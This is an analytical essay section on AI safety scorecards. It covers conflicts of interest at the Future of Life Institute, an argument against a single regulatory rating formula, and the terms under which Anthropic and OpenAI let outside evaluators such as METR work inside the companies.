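### Who pays for AI scorecards

AI scorecards have different conflicts of interest, because most are free and the companies don't pay for their grades. The Future of Life Institute, which grades xAI, got most of its money from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. There is no sign that his gift helped xAI, which scored badly.

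Other AI raters have closer ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI rated G42's framework after helping to write it, and MLCommons's members include AI developers. The EU's rules would require an ESG rater with similar ties to manage and disclose them, though these ties don't show that any grade was wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's main conflict of interest is that it both campaigns on AI and grades AI companies. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call. Stuart Russell, one of the index's seven reviewers, signed the statement, and two other reviewers founded organisations that campaign on AI.

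A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's policy. There is a case for including the indicator, since someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may reasonably expect a responsible company to support a ban. But a company could also oppose the ban because it expects less careful developers to ignore it, and the indicator doesn't distinguish that company from one that doesn't care about the risk.

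The index also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Under equal weights, the survey and the statement together could change a company's overall score by 0.14 points, more than enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If no company endorses the statement, that indicator lowers every score equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

The institute could settle the matter by publishing a second set of scores without these two indicators. In its 2026 survey, the institute asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially. The institute and other scorecard publishers could disclose the same information about their own funders and reviewers.

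A campaigning rater has less reason than a commercial one to flatter large customers. It may instead be too harsh on the whole industry, which would make the grades too low without necessarily changing how the companies rank.

### The case against a standard rating

In their policy article, Berg and colleagues argue that regulators should not respond to raters' disagreements and conflicts of interest by imposing one formula on all of them. They say a standard formula would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and remove raters' incentive to find a better one.

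They also argue that no formula can represent everyone's values. Suppose three investors rank companies A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so a regulator has no best company to put first.

Averages also permit trade-offs that many people would reject. In one of Berg and colleagues' examples, a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, for an average of 40. It could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people a little better and keep the same average. In the AI Safety Index, a company could likewise offset a drop from a C to an F in risk assessment by rising from an F to a C in information sharing.

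Berg and colleagues would instead standardise what companies disclose. They would also make raters publish their methods and use a common set of categories, so that investors could compare, for example, all raters' scores for water. Raters would then work from the same facts, though they would still judge them differently.

The evidence for the first part of this plan is mixed. Raters disagreed more after disclosure mandates in Christensen and colleagues' study, but less under Hong Kong's standard format in Liu's. Berg and colleagues received funding from several financial companies, including the index provider Qontigo, which has since become part of the ESG rater ISS STOXX. That funding doesn't make their argument wrong, but raters would prefer this plan to a compulsory formula.

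The argument is weakest for missing data, because a regulator could make every rater publish how much data it has on each company without telling raters how to weight the results.

### Letting evaluators inside

Even with better disclosure, the company still decides what outsiders see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident examiners, the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

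OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

These terms affect how useful the reports are to a scorecard. Redactions can keep readers from checking a verdict, as in METR's earlier work on Anthropic. Delays can keep a finding out of a scorecard. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its last index on June 3, so a bad finding held back from May to July would have missed that edition. An agreed scope can also stop an evaluator from following a problem into another part of the company.

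The comparison with bank examiners is generous to Anthropic. Examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has some reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it. Having several evaluators, as OpenAI does, should reduce this risk, because another evaluator's report could embarrass one that went easy on the company.

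The two announcements cover the two companies with the highest scores in the AI Safety Index, but not Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral. A regulator would choose the reverse, since we would learn the most by inspecting the companies with the least public evidence. We should expect such gaps in a voluntary system, because a company with something to hide has little reason to invite inspectors in.

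From 2028, Illinois's audits could bring independent reviewers into more of these companies, but only those above both thresholds. A small developer with a powerful model could still avoid an audit, and would probably get a low grade for publishing so little, whether or not it was careful.
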